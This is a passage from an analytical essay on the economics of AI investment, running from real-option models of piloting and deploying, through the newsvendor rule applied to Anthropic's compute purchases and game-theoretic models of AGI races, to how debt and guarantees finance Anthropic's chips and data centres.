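- If it runs a pilot, it pays a small cost c now and its capability rises by ℓ. At the second date it deploys if (k₀ + ℓ)M is greater than I, and earns the difference.

Tewari calls ρ "modularity". It is high if the company can replace the AI model without rebuilding the software and procedures around it, and low if they depend on the quirks of one model.

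His example uses k₀ = 0.8, d = 0.2, ℓ = 0.4, m₀ = 1, I = 2 and c = 0.12, with money at the second date worth 5% less than money now. To see the effect of uncertainty, suppose first that M is certain to be 1.8, and then that it is equally likely to be 1 or 2.6, which also averages 1.8.

| Action | M certain to be 1.8 | M equally likely to be 1 or 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy, with ρ = 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
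| Deploy, with ρ = 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Pilot | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Wait | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Uncertainty makes waiting and piloting more valuable because the company can stay out if AI turns out badly and still benefit if it turns out well. A company that has already deployed gains as much from a good surprise as it would lose from an equally large bad one, so only the average outcome matters to it. With a modular system, the company should deploy if it knows that M will be 1.8, but run a pilot if M could be either 1 or 2.6, which also average 1.8.

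Expecting faster progress is different from being less certain about it. If the whole range of possible values of M moves up by one unit, a waiting company gains k₀ multiplied by P, the probability that it will want to deploy at the second date. A company that has deployed gains ρ(k₀ + d). Ignoring the discount, which is the same for both, faster expected progress therefore favours delay if

k₀P > ρ(k₀ + d)

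If k₀ = 1, d = 0.2 and P = 0.9, the left side is 0.9. The right side is 0.6 when ρ = 0.5, which makes delay more attractive relative to deployment, and 0.96 when ρ = 0.8, which makes delay less attractive. The two sides are equal at ρ = 0.75. A company that builds its system around one model could therefore have more reason to wait the more it believes in AI. But the condition only determines which way the comparison moves, so deployment is still the better choice if it was much better to begin with.

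Tewari also derives how modular a system must be for immediate deployment to beat both alternatives. With his illustrative values and a moderate amount of uncertainty, the required ρ is about 0.66 when the expected quality of future AI is 1.4, 0.48 when it is 1.8, and 0.73 when it is 2.4. Higher expected quality at first favors immediate deployment, because a modular system can absorb some of the improvement. Beyond some point it favors the pilot more, because a company that has run one can buy the improved AI outright. The model leaves out the cost of modularity, which in practice can make a system slower and more expensive to build.

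A pilot is better than waiting only if it adds more to the value of the later decision than it costs. In the table's uncertain case, the pilot is worth up to 0.49, about four times its price, but in the certain case it is worth only 0.15. Both figures depend on ℓ, the capability the company keeps. An impressive demonstration of one model may leave the company with almost none, whereas it will still benefit next year from knowing whether it can legally use its data, how to measure output quality and which cases need human judgement.

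Two of the model's simplifications bias its results in opposite directions. The model ends at the second date, so a company that deploys late has only one period to recover the full cost, which makes waiting look worse than it is. A company that deploys early cannot buy a second, better system, which makes deploying early look worse if AI improves enormously. Tewari's conclusion that rapid progress can justify more pilots and fewer full deployments is sound under his assumptions, but the exact boundaries depend on them.

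### When the argument for waiting applies

Waiting has no option value if a company can get its money back. A monthly subscription to an AI tool is a small commitment, so a company that is unsure about one may as well try it. But recovering only part of the cost may not be enough. If the firm in the widget example could sell its $800 factory next year if the price of widgets fell, it would have to get about $740 for building now to be as good as waiting. Pindyck notes that even ordinary office equipment resells for well below its purchase price, even when it is new, and that firms cannot recover much of what they spend on hiring and training. A company that adopts AI may therefore have large sunk costs even if it owns no chips.

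The firm must also expect to learn something that could change its decision. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) says to invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. If the widget firm could not see next year's price and had to rely on a report about it when deciding next year, the report would have to be right about five times in six for waiting to be worthwhile.

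News about AI trends may be less useful than that. By Laplace's rule, a trend that has lasted four years has an 83% chance of lasting a fifth. If it does, the estimate for the following year rises only to 86%. A firm that would invest at 83% would also invest at 86%, so waiting a year can help it only if the trend breaks, and the chance of that is 17%. That risk may still justify waiting if a break would ruin the firm, but it is a weak reason to give up a year of revenue if the firm could absorb the loss.

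A company can't settle every question by watching. It can read about the next model for free, but it won't find out whether its staff trust the system until they use it. This is the best argument for pilots. It is also the best argument for full deployment when d is large, because problems may appear only at full scale.

Finally, the opportunity has to stay open. A mining lease or patent expires on a fixed date, and rivals may take a market first. Tewari accounts for this by subtracting a cost from the value of waiting and of piloting, which makes early deployment more attractive. Construction time has a similar effect. In Pindyck's example, the factory appears as soon as the firm pays for it, but a developer that waits a year for news about demand and then takes two years to build can't serve that demand for three years. Developers can reduce the problem by doing slow, inexpensive steps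 early, such as applying for a grid connection, which keeps open the right to build and costs far less than building.

### Whether the firm will really stop

The value of a pilot also depends on the firm's willingness to end it. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that a series of small investments is not automatically a real option, because splitting a cost into stages limits the loss only if the firm stops when the news is bad. Unlike a financial option, a business project usually has no expiry date and no market price beyond the firm's influence, and the people who run it can always change the product or look for other customers.

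They call the resulting problem the "impossibility of proving failure". A trial can prove that a technology works in one setting, but a failed trial cannot prove that it would never work with more time, more money or a different market. The project's managers, whose careers depend on it, are likely to argue for continuing. Executives who oversee many projects can more easily let one go, but they know less about it. Managers at one technology company used the name "death row" for projects that the firm kept extending after formally recognising that they should end.

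In Tewari's model, the pilot in the uncertain case is worth 0.41 because the company stops if AI does not improve. If the company deployed regardless, the pilot would be worth 0.03, the same as with no uncertainty. Even a one-in-seven chance of failing to stop when AI does not improve would make the pilot slightly worse than deploying a modular system at once.

Failing AI projects are especially hard to abandon because their managers can say that the next model will fix them, and will sometimes be right. Companies can also have sound reasons to finish projects that they should never have started. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) calls this rational escalation. Suppose a company has spent $6 million on a system, needs another $4 million to finish it, and now expects it to be worth $7 million. It should finish, because another $4 million will get it a system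 worth $7 million, even though it will lose $3 million overall. If the company assumed at the start that it could abandon the project cheaply at this stage, it overvalued the option.

Adner and Levinthal suggest that firms should set milestones, strict deadlines and a narrow target market in advance, and accept that they will sometimes abandon a project that has led to a useful discovery. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, object that this makes abandonment too central, since firms can also expand, shrink or redirect a project, and that criteria set at the start reflect only what the firm knew then. Adner and Levinthal reply in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that their critics treat a real trade-off as only a problem of implementation.

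McGrath and her colleagues are right that redirecting a project can be valuable, but a firm that can always redirect has no limit on what it may spend, and that limit keeps a pilot cheap. They had other industries in mind, and the trade-off between flexibility and limited spending may be milder for AI pilots. A company can close a failed pilot on its deadline, keep the test cases and rerun them on each new model. This costs little and doesn't require a permanent team with a stake in the result.

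## How much capacity to buy before demand is known

A developer that decides not to wait still has to choose how much computing capacity to order before it knows how many customers it will have. It will have to turn some customers away if it orders too little, and pay for chips it doesn't need if it orders too much. Dario Amodei has explained in unusual detail how Anthropic makes this choice, and events tested his reasoning within months.

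### Amodei's reasoning

At a New York Times conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had to decide its 2027 capacity more or less immediately, because a data centre takes one to two years to build. Its revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years and was approaching $10 billion, but he did not know whether it would be $20 billion or $50 billion the next year, according to the Sources newsletter's report on the event, *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little capacity and could go bankrupt if it bought too much.

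Dario Amodei gave an example in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic had begun the year with annualized revenue of about $10 billion. Tenfold growth would take that to $100 billion by the end of the year and, if repeated, to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. On that basis, Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute per year starting then, or $5 trillion over five years. Amodei said that if it did so and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company.

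Because growth compounds, a company could be nearly right about AI and still owe several times its revenue. If revenue starts at $10 billion and grows fivefold a year, it reaches $250 billion after two years, a quarter of the $1 trillion yearly bill for capacity. If tenfold growth arrives a year late, revenue is $100 billion, a tenth of the bill.

Anthropic therefore plans for the 10th percentile, an outcome so poor that only a tenth of possible outcomes are worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* quotes the company as saying that even then, "we think we can pay for it". This rule limits Anthropic's compute purchases to what it could pay for in that outcome, which can be more than its customers need, because each dollar of compute should bring in more than a dollar of revenue. Amodei said that the company's margins determine how much room for error it has.

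Patel thought this caution was hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years. He argued that such a system would be worth trillions of dollars, so its owner should want as much compute as possible, yet Amodei was acting as if he thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei replied that he found it hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions before 2030. He also said that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centres that year and roughly tripling that amount each year, so it would be spending trillions a year by 2028 or 2029, as his forecast implied.

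Amodei makes the better argument in this exchange. An order that would bankrupt the company if growth fell short makes sense only if the probability of tenfold growth is close to 100%, so his refusal to order $1 trillion of compute shows only that he thought the probability was lower than that. Patel's stronger point was that a competitor might place the larger order. Amodei conceded that the competitor would gain something, but said it might go bankrupt first.

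### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who orders the day's papers in the morning and cannot return the leftovers. Let Cu be the cost of a shortage, meaning the profit lost on each paper that a customer wanted and the seller did not have. Let Co be the cost of a surplus, meaning the loss on each paper left at the end of the day. If D is demand, the seller should order the Qth paper as long as

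P(D ≥ Q) × Cu > P(D < Q) × Co

This is the break-even formula applied to one paper, with Cu as the gain and Co as the loss. The first few papers will almost certainly sell, but each extra one is less likely to. The seller should stop when the chance of selling the next paper falls to Co/(Cu + Co). At that point, the probability that the order covers all the demand is

Cu/(Cu + Co)

A newspaper seller who loses as much from being one paper short as from having one left over should stock enough to meet demand half the time. If being one short costs four times as much as having one left over, the seller should stock enough to meet demand 80% of the time.

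An AI developer might expect its customers to need 20, 50 or 100 units of capacity, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A unit costs 1 and earns 1.6 if a customer uses it, so Cu, the profit lost on each unit of unmet demand, is 0.6. Amodei used similar figures in a simplified model of the industry, in which $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue. Capacity comes in blocks of 20, 50 or 100, which cover demand with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 1. The developer should choose the smallest block that covers demand with at least the required probability.

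| Buyer | Cost of surplus | Cu/(Cu + Co) | Order | Average profit | Profit if demand is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot resell surplus | 1 | 0.375 | 50 | 20.4 | −18 |
| Can resell surplus at 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 100 | 29.3 | 0 |
| Cannot resell, and must survive the 10th percentile | 1 | Does not apply | 20 | 12 | 12 |

All three buyers have the same forecast, but the largest order is five times the smallest. Someone who inferred the buyers' forecasts from their orders would wrongly conclude that the buyer who can resell capacity is optimistic and the one who has to survive is sceptical.

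The 10th percentile of demand is 20 units, because there is a one-in-five chance that demand is that low. A buyer with no savings that ordered 50 would then be 18 short when the bill arrived. Avoiding that risk lowers its average profit by 8.4. If it could order any amount, it could pay for 32 units, since 20 units of demand bring in 32 of revenue, and the reduction would be about 5. With a higher margin, it could order more. Anthropic earned a little over $2 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). At $2 of revenue per dollar of compute, the buyer could pay for 40 units. Even at the original margin, a buyer with savings of 18 could safely order 50.

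### What happens to a surplus

The buyer that orders 100 units relies on a resale price of 0.85 even when demand is at its lowest. That is reasonable if only its own demand has fallen, but in an industry-wide slump other firms would be selling capacity too. If the resale price fell to 0.2 whenever demand was 20, an order of 100 would earn 18.9 on average and lose 52 in the bad case. An order of 50 would be better, earning 21.6 on average and losing 12 in the bad case.

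AI developers can also use spare capacity themselves. In Amodei's simplified model, a developer buys $100 billion of compute and plans to use half to serve customers and half for research. Each dollar of compute used to serve customers brings in $3 of revenue, so the developer makes a profit of $50 billion if demand matches the plan. If customers need only $25 billion of compute, it loses $25 billion but has $75 billion of compute for research. If they need $70 billion, it makes $110 billion but has only $30 billion of compute left for research. Amodei concludes that developers in this industry profit when they underestimate demand and lose money when they overestimate it.

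Using surplus capacity for research makes it less wasteful, but only up to a point. Amodei said that research has diminishing returns, so that raising the research budget from $50 billion to $70 billion would improve the resulting model only slightly. Any revenue from the research would also come after the developer has to pay its suppliers, so this use of the surplus helps a company with large reserves much more than one that could run out of money this year.

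Better chips also make a surplus more expensive. A company that orders three years of capacity at once will have to serve customers who arrive in the third year with first-year chips, while one that orders annually can give them newer hardware. If next year's chips do the same work for 30% less, the company overpaid by 30% of the price of every unit that stands idle this year, even if a customer eventually uses it. Even a buyer with no doubts about demand therefore has a reason to spread out purchases.

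### The case for buying more

Several executives consider underinvesting the greater danger. On Alphabet's results call for the second quarter of 2024, an analyst suggested that the industry might soon have too much AI capacity. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", as Sherwood News reported. Alphabet's capital expenditure had almost doubled in a year, to $13 billion for the quarter.

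Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made a similar argument in September 2025. He thought it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble (Molla, *Zuckerberg: AI might be a bubble*), yet Meta planned to spend $600 billion on American data centres and other infrastructure through 2028. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), he said misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he saw a higher risk in building too slowly if superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans, proved possible within three years.

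Pichai and Zuckerberg could agree with Amodei's forecast and still order more capacity, because their companies can survive a larger mistake. Alphabet can use spare servers for its search engine, its video service or its cloud customers. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $119.8 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, about ten times Anthropic's. But both men were defending spending already under way, and neither said how much greater the risk of underinvesting was than the risk of overinvesting, so their argument supports a larger order without showing how large it should be.

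OpenAI made the same case to investors in April 2026, without Alphabet's profits to fall back on, in a memo titled "Compute is the ballgame" (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). OpenAI had expanded from 0.2 gigawatts of capacity in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025 and planned to have 30 by 2030. It estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and would have 7 or 8 by the end of 2027. The memo followed Anthropic's announcement of a powerful new model (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic*, 2026), so OpenAI had an obvious reason to emphasize the measure on which it was ahead.

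Competition raises the cost of a shortage because customers who can't get what they need may go elsewhere and stay there. In the example, a buyer that cannot resell should order 100 units instead of 50 only if Cu/(Cu + Co) is above 0.7, which requires Cu to be more than 2.33. Losing a customer for one year means losing 0.6 in profit, so the larger order makes sense only if each customer turned away would stay away for nearly four years.

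### How Anthropic's caution turned out

Anthropic ran short of compute almost immediately. In May 2026, Amodei attributed the company's "difficulties with compute" to 80-fold growth when it had planned for tenfold, according to VentureBeat. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, is misleading. Revenue roughly tripled in the quarter, and tripling for four quarters in a row would multiply it by 81. Amodei's claim to have planned for tenfold growth is also hard to reconcile with his February interview. He said then that the capacity he had bought would not cover "the full 10x", so tenfold growth alone would probably have caused a shortage.

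Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about tighter usage limits, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions, although software bugs had also made the tool worse. Anthropic then rented an entire data centre in Memphis from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, and gained access to 220,000 chips within a month. Building a new site would have taken far longer, but a rival had capacity available. Anthropic's caution therefore did it less harm than it would have if everyone had been equally cautious. By October, it had agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029.

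The shortage was also partly Anthropic's choice. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). It could presumably have used some of its research chips to serve customers, but evidently valued the research more.

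Revenue kept growing despite the shortage, reportedly reaching an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July, up from $9 billion at the start of the year. No one can know how much higher it would have been with more capacity, but the shortage clearly did not cripple the business. Growth then slowed to 45% in the third quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to customers' disappointment with some of Anthropic's models.

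The third-quarter figures allow a rough test of the order that Amodei refused to place. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, it would reach an annual rate of about $430 billion by the end of 2027, less than half of the $1 trillion a year that the company would have owed. Amodei was right to reject that order, though he underestimated growth in early 2026 and should probably have bought more capacity than he did.

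Anthropic has since ordered much more. Its October 2026 prospectus for a public share sale disclosed commitments that Forlini puts at $542 billion to $567 billion, Kahn at up to $750 billion including leased chips, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Even the lowest estimate equals about eight years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though some contracts run for up to 20 years. The prospectus also lists failing to secure enough compute as a significant risk. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, which makes a larger order safer. But an outsider cannot tell whether the total still satisfies the 10th-percentile rule without knowing what Anthropic now considers a bad outcome.

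### Building before a rival does

Competition affects when to invest as well as how much. For example, suppose two developers are considering the same $8 billion project in a market that only one of them can win. The market is equally likely to be worth $40 billion or nothing, and both will find out which next year. This example leaves out interest.

A developer with no rival should wait. Starting now would earn an average of $12 billion ($20 billion − $8 billion). Waiting and investing only after good news would earn $32 billion half the time, an average of $16 billion.

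If the news is good, two developers will both enter next year, each with an even chance of winning, so each expects half of ($20 billion − $8 billion), or $6 billion, from waiting. If one starts today, the other has to follow at once or give up. Let q be the probability that the first developer wins if the other follows. The follower then expects 20(1 − q) − 8 billion dollars, which is positive only if q is below 60%.

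If q is above 60%, the second developer stays out and the first earns $12 billion, twice the $6 billion it would get if both waited, so each wants to start first. If q is below 60%, the second developer follows and the first earns 20q − 8 billion dollars, which is less than $4 billion, so both are better off waiting for the news.

In 1985, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed how the fear of being second makes firms invest earlier and earlier, until leading is worth no more than following. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) traces the later work that combined this idea with real options. In the example, the developer that stays out earns nothing, so if the two could have started in earlier years, one would have started as soon as the market's average value rose slightly above the $8 billion cost. In the base case for the investment threshold, a firm with no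 rival would wait until that value reached twice the cost.

Helen Weeds found in 2002 that both firms may instead delay when the value of the prize and the success of the research are uncertain enough. Tan reports that Weeds compared the firms to marathon runners who keep pace with one another, each putting off the sprint. The delay can end once one firm expects the other to start. If q is 55%, a developer that is sure its rival will start tomorrow should start today, because the leader expects $3 billion and the follower only $1 billion.

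The long construction time of a data centre raises q, since a rival that sees the site being cleared may need two years to catch up. The rental market lowers q, because the rival can rent capacity instead of building it. Anthropic waited a month for the Memphis site, which suggests that a head start in construction is worth less than the building schedule implies, at least while someone has capacity to rent out.

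### Races that could end in disaster for everyone

The developers in that example can lose only what they invest. Tan considers a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work, in which a failure would harm the winner and the loser equally. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, D each side's loss in a disaster, and S the share of the value that goes to the follower. The payoffs are

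leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a firm leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π).

In one example, deployment costs 10 and has an 80% chance of being safe, each firm loses 100 in a disaster, and the follower gains nothing. A firm would then rather lead than follow if the value V exceeds 12.5, but leading has a positive expected value only if V exceeds 37.5. When V is 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower expects to lose 20, so both race to deploy even though each expects deployment to leave it worse off. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the disaster loss rises to 1,000, the upper threshold rises to 262.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5.

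A firm that considers itself safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI would be safe with 80% probability and its rival's with 75%, its threshold for deploying falls from 12.5 to 6.25. A larger potential disaster then makes it deploy sooner, because it believes deploying first reduces the risk for everyone.

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying if the firm does not. If neither deploys, both get zero, which is better than losing 14. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can choose restraint before a race begins, and that choice is stable when the loss from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that his model describes a race already under way, where each side assumes the other will accelerate. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a firm that stops can get its rival to stop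 too.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve their technology at a steady pace until they choose to stop for good. Further development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, while stopping lets them keep earning from what they have already built. If its rival has stopped, a firm should continue only while the yearly percentage growth in its profits from further progress exceeds the yearly risk of disaster. For example, if progress raises profits by 10% a year, the firm should continue when the risk is 6% a year and stop when it is 12%.

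Suppose each of two firms sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational. Then neither will go past the point where it would stop if its rival were standing still, because it knows that the rival will see it stop and stop too. If each firm takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may keep going until disaster is certain, because stopping alone gives up profit without ending the danger.

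The outcome also depends on trust. If each firm thinks the other is probably a reckless type that never stops, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they might either stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms almost always stop. Faster detection can make things worse when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

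Fudenberg and Koh begin with remarks from January 2026 by Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, but Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Firms give up nothing by making such statements, but one would expect them from firms that would stop if they trusted each other to stop too.

The cancellation in both models has a parallel in the newsvendor rule, although the models are about developing or deploying AI rather than buying capacity. A buyer that expects its rivals to run the same risk whatever it does will leave the disaster out of both the cost of a shortage and the cost of a surplus. It may then place the same order as a buyer that sees no danger.

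### Whether the first mover keeps its lead

Much of the argument for racing depends on the winner keeping most of the value. In Tan's example, giving the follower 40% of the value instead of nothing raises the threshold for racing from 12.5 to 62.5. Leading then also breaks even at 62.5, so the suicide region disappears. If the follower gets half or more, nobody has a reason to rush.

So far, leads in AI have been short. In August 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at $13 billion a year, well ahead of Anthropic's. A year later, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI had passed $40 billion, but Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion. The gap is smaller than it looks because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Even so, Anthropic caught up with OpenAI, which was larger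 and, by its own estimate, had more computing capacity. Anthropic then struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others. Alphabet has far more money than either, yet Pichai conceded in July 2026 that it was behind in coding.

Amodei expects AI to resemble cloud computing, with three or perhaps four large suppliers whose models are good at different things. That would leave a follower with a substantial share of the market.

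The record is much less informative about AI that can improve itself. A developer whose models speed up its own research might pull further ahead each month, and rivals could then be unable to catch up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its competitors if it does not achieve this. Companies have to list serious risks in a prospectus, so the statement is weaker evidence than a forecast, but it does suggest that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously.

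How much a buyer should order depends partly on how long it expects leads to last. If leads remain short, a company can often win back the customers it turns away, and losing one will rarely cost it nearly four years of profit. In the newsvendor example, it should order 50 units if it cannot resell the surplus. A buyer that expects the next lead to be permanent could reasonably order 100 with the same demand forecast, provided it can survive being wrong.

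## Who bears the loss if growth slows

A company that orders too much capacity may share the loss with its landlord, lenders and chip supplier, who usually agree to this in return for interest or extra sales. How much they could lose depends on how much they have already spent, how much they have promised, and how much they have only planned to spend.

### Spent, owed and planned

Five companies do most of the spending. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles their capital expenditure from company filings, earnings announcements and, for Microsoft, analysts' estimates. The last column of the table below gives the later plans that Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*.

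| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, plans in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 200 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 180 | up to 205 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 175 | about 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135 | up to 145 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 | not given |
| Total | 226 | 381 | 755 | |

Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. The same companies were already spending about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, on warehouses and ordinary cloud servers among other things. But the table leaves out smaller builders such as xAI and CoreWeave, which added about $38 billion in 2025. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gives the total spent so far. If growth slows, the owners can recover only what the buildings and chips can still earn.

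The five companies have committed to pay much more than they have spent. Their signed commitments in late October came to more than $3 trillion by Bloomberg's count, as reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Of this, $1.3 trillion is future lease payments and $1.9 trillion is other purchases, such as equipment, construction and energy, according to a Chinese account of the same count, *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026). Alphabet, which owns Google, has promised more than $1 trillion, almost eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta has promised more than $800 billion.

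A slowdown would cost these companies much less than $3 trillion. Nearly half of Meta's total is for data centre leases that have not started, with payments lasting up to 30 years. Spread evenly over 30 years, $400 billion is about $13 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Meta plans to invest in 2026. The $3 trillion also includes content licences and parts for Meta's consumer devices, though it omits existing leases and debts. Adding Anthropic's commitments of more than $500 billion could count some spending twice, because Anthropic may owe Google for capacity that Google itself owes a landlord for.

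Free cash flow, the cash a business brings in minus its capital expenditure, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world. Oracle's turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to be positive again by 2028, partly because suppliers will finance some equipment and customers will pay in advance. A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares, and borrowing or selling shares shifts more of the risk to lenders and new shareholders.

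Leases that have not begun are the least visible commitments, because accounting rules keep the rent off the tenant's list of debts until the landlord finishes the building. Microsoft had $92.7 billion of these leases in June 2025, $155.1 billion in December and $196.6 billion in March 2026, with start dates as late as its 2031 financial year. Microsoft must pay the rent even if demand disappoints, though it may be able to end a lease if the landlord is late. In February 2025, analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had ended leases for a couple of hundred megawatts and had cited delays to buildings and power.

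Plans are much easier to drop. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies will invest $1.09 trillion in 2027, but when they wrote, none of the companies had issued formal guidance for that year. Even a project under construction can be stopped before most of the money is spent, because the chips come last. A 4-gigawatt project might cost $200 billion, with $25 billion spent on early steps such as permits and power, $40 billion on buildings from about 18 months before opening, and $135 billion on computing equipment in the final year. A developer that stops a year before opening has spent at most a third of the budget, and a site with a power connection keeps much of its value for several years. The main danger is committing to buy the chips too early, since a developer can owe money for equipment that hasn't arrived.

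### Who pays for Anthropic's chips

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance data centres that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when the company's revenue was below $9 billion a year. About $35 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPUs, specialised AI chips that Broadcom helps design and supply.

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the racks of chips for five years.
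2. AI XPV Platform, a company set up for this deal alone, borrows $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages.
3. It buys the racks as they arrive. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, so that the debt doesn't run far ahead of the equipment securing it.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers most of what the protected lenders are still owed.

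AI XPV Platform is a special-purpose vehicle, a company that holds the assets, contracts and debts of one transaction. Its lenders can see which rent and racks back their loans. Broadcom can promise a fixed maximum without itself borrowing the purchase price.

The lenders accept different risks. Senior lenders supply $30 billion, have Broadcom's support and get their money back before anyone else. Most of them earn 5.75% a year. Junior lenders supply the other $4.5 billion at 8.5%, without Broadcom's support. Broadcom's reported maximum payment is $29 billion. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the whole debt outstanding, which is harsher than the real schedule allows because Anthropic starts repaying before the last racks arrive. The losses would then depend on the resale price of the racks:

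| Racks sell for | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $2.5 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $12 billion | $4.5 billion | $18 billion | nothing |
| $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $0.5 billion |

The senior lenders are safe unless the racks sell for less than $1 billion or Broadcom itself can't pay. Broadcom carries most of the risk of a serious default, in return for selling more equipment.

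Anthropic's shareholders lose before any of these parties. If revenue is disappointing but still covers the rent, every lender gets paid in full, while Anthropic has less to spend on research and its shares fall. Because Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, this outcome is much more likely than default in the next year or two.

The interest rates give a rough idea of how likely the junior lenders thought a default was. If the 5.75% loans were safe and a default wiped out the junior loans, the junior rate of 8.5% would compensate for a default risk of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. If junior lenders expected to recover half their money, it would compensate for a risk of about 5% a year. Lenders also want extra return for bearing risk, so their actual estimate of the default risk was probably lower.

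Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing, and notes that some investors lent without Broadcom's protection. Those investors supplied only 13% of the money, so the deal is better evidence that investors trust Broadcom than that they trust Anthropic.

Broadcom's promise is also weakest when lenders would need it most. If Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had collapsed, Broadcom's own sales would probably be falling and used racks would be cheap. Broadcom has other businesses and could presumably survive one such default, but it and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. If Broadcom promised $29 billion for each gigawatt, the total would be about $580 billion, before subtracting what customers had already repaid.

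### The buildings around the chips

Separate loans totalling about $15.2 billion pay for the data centres at five sites. At one of these, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. It will rent the finished buildings to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which will provide the capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to step in if Fluidstack stops paying, and received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return.

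The party most exposed to losses changes as the project advances. During construction, the lenders depend on TeraWulf's promise to finish the buildings, because Google's support for each building starts only when that building's lease begins. Once Fluidstack moves in, a shortfall in Anthropic's payments would hurt Fluidstack first and then Google, which could pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay to end it. The lenders would lose money if Google's payments and the value of the buildings were too small to cover the debt. After the initial ten-year lease, TeraWulf has to find a new tenant if Fluidstack doesn't renew.

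Fluidstack's lease on the buildings lasts twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the TPUs. Someone will therefore have to decide around 2031 whether to fill the buildings with new chips, and the rent will be due even if they don't.

In this arrangement, Google designs the chips, acts as the landlord's guarantor and invests in Anthropic, so it would lose money in several ways if Anthropic failed. It could absorb those losses more easily than any lender to a single site. The arrangement moves risk towards the companies with the most money, which makes a chain of bankruptcies less likely but doesn't reduce the total loss.

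### Promises to pay for unused capacity

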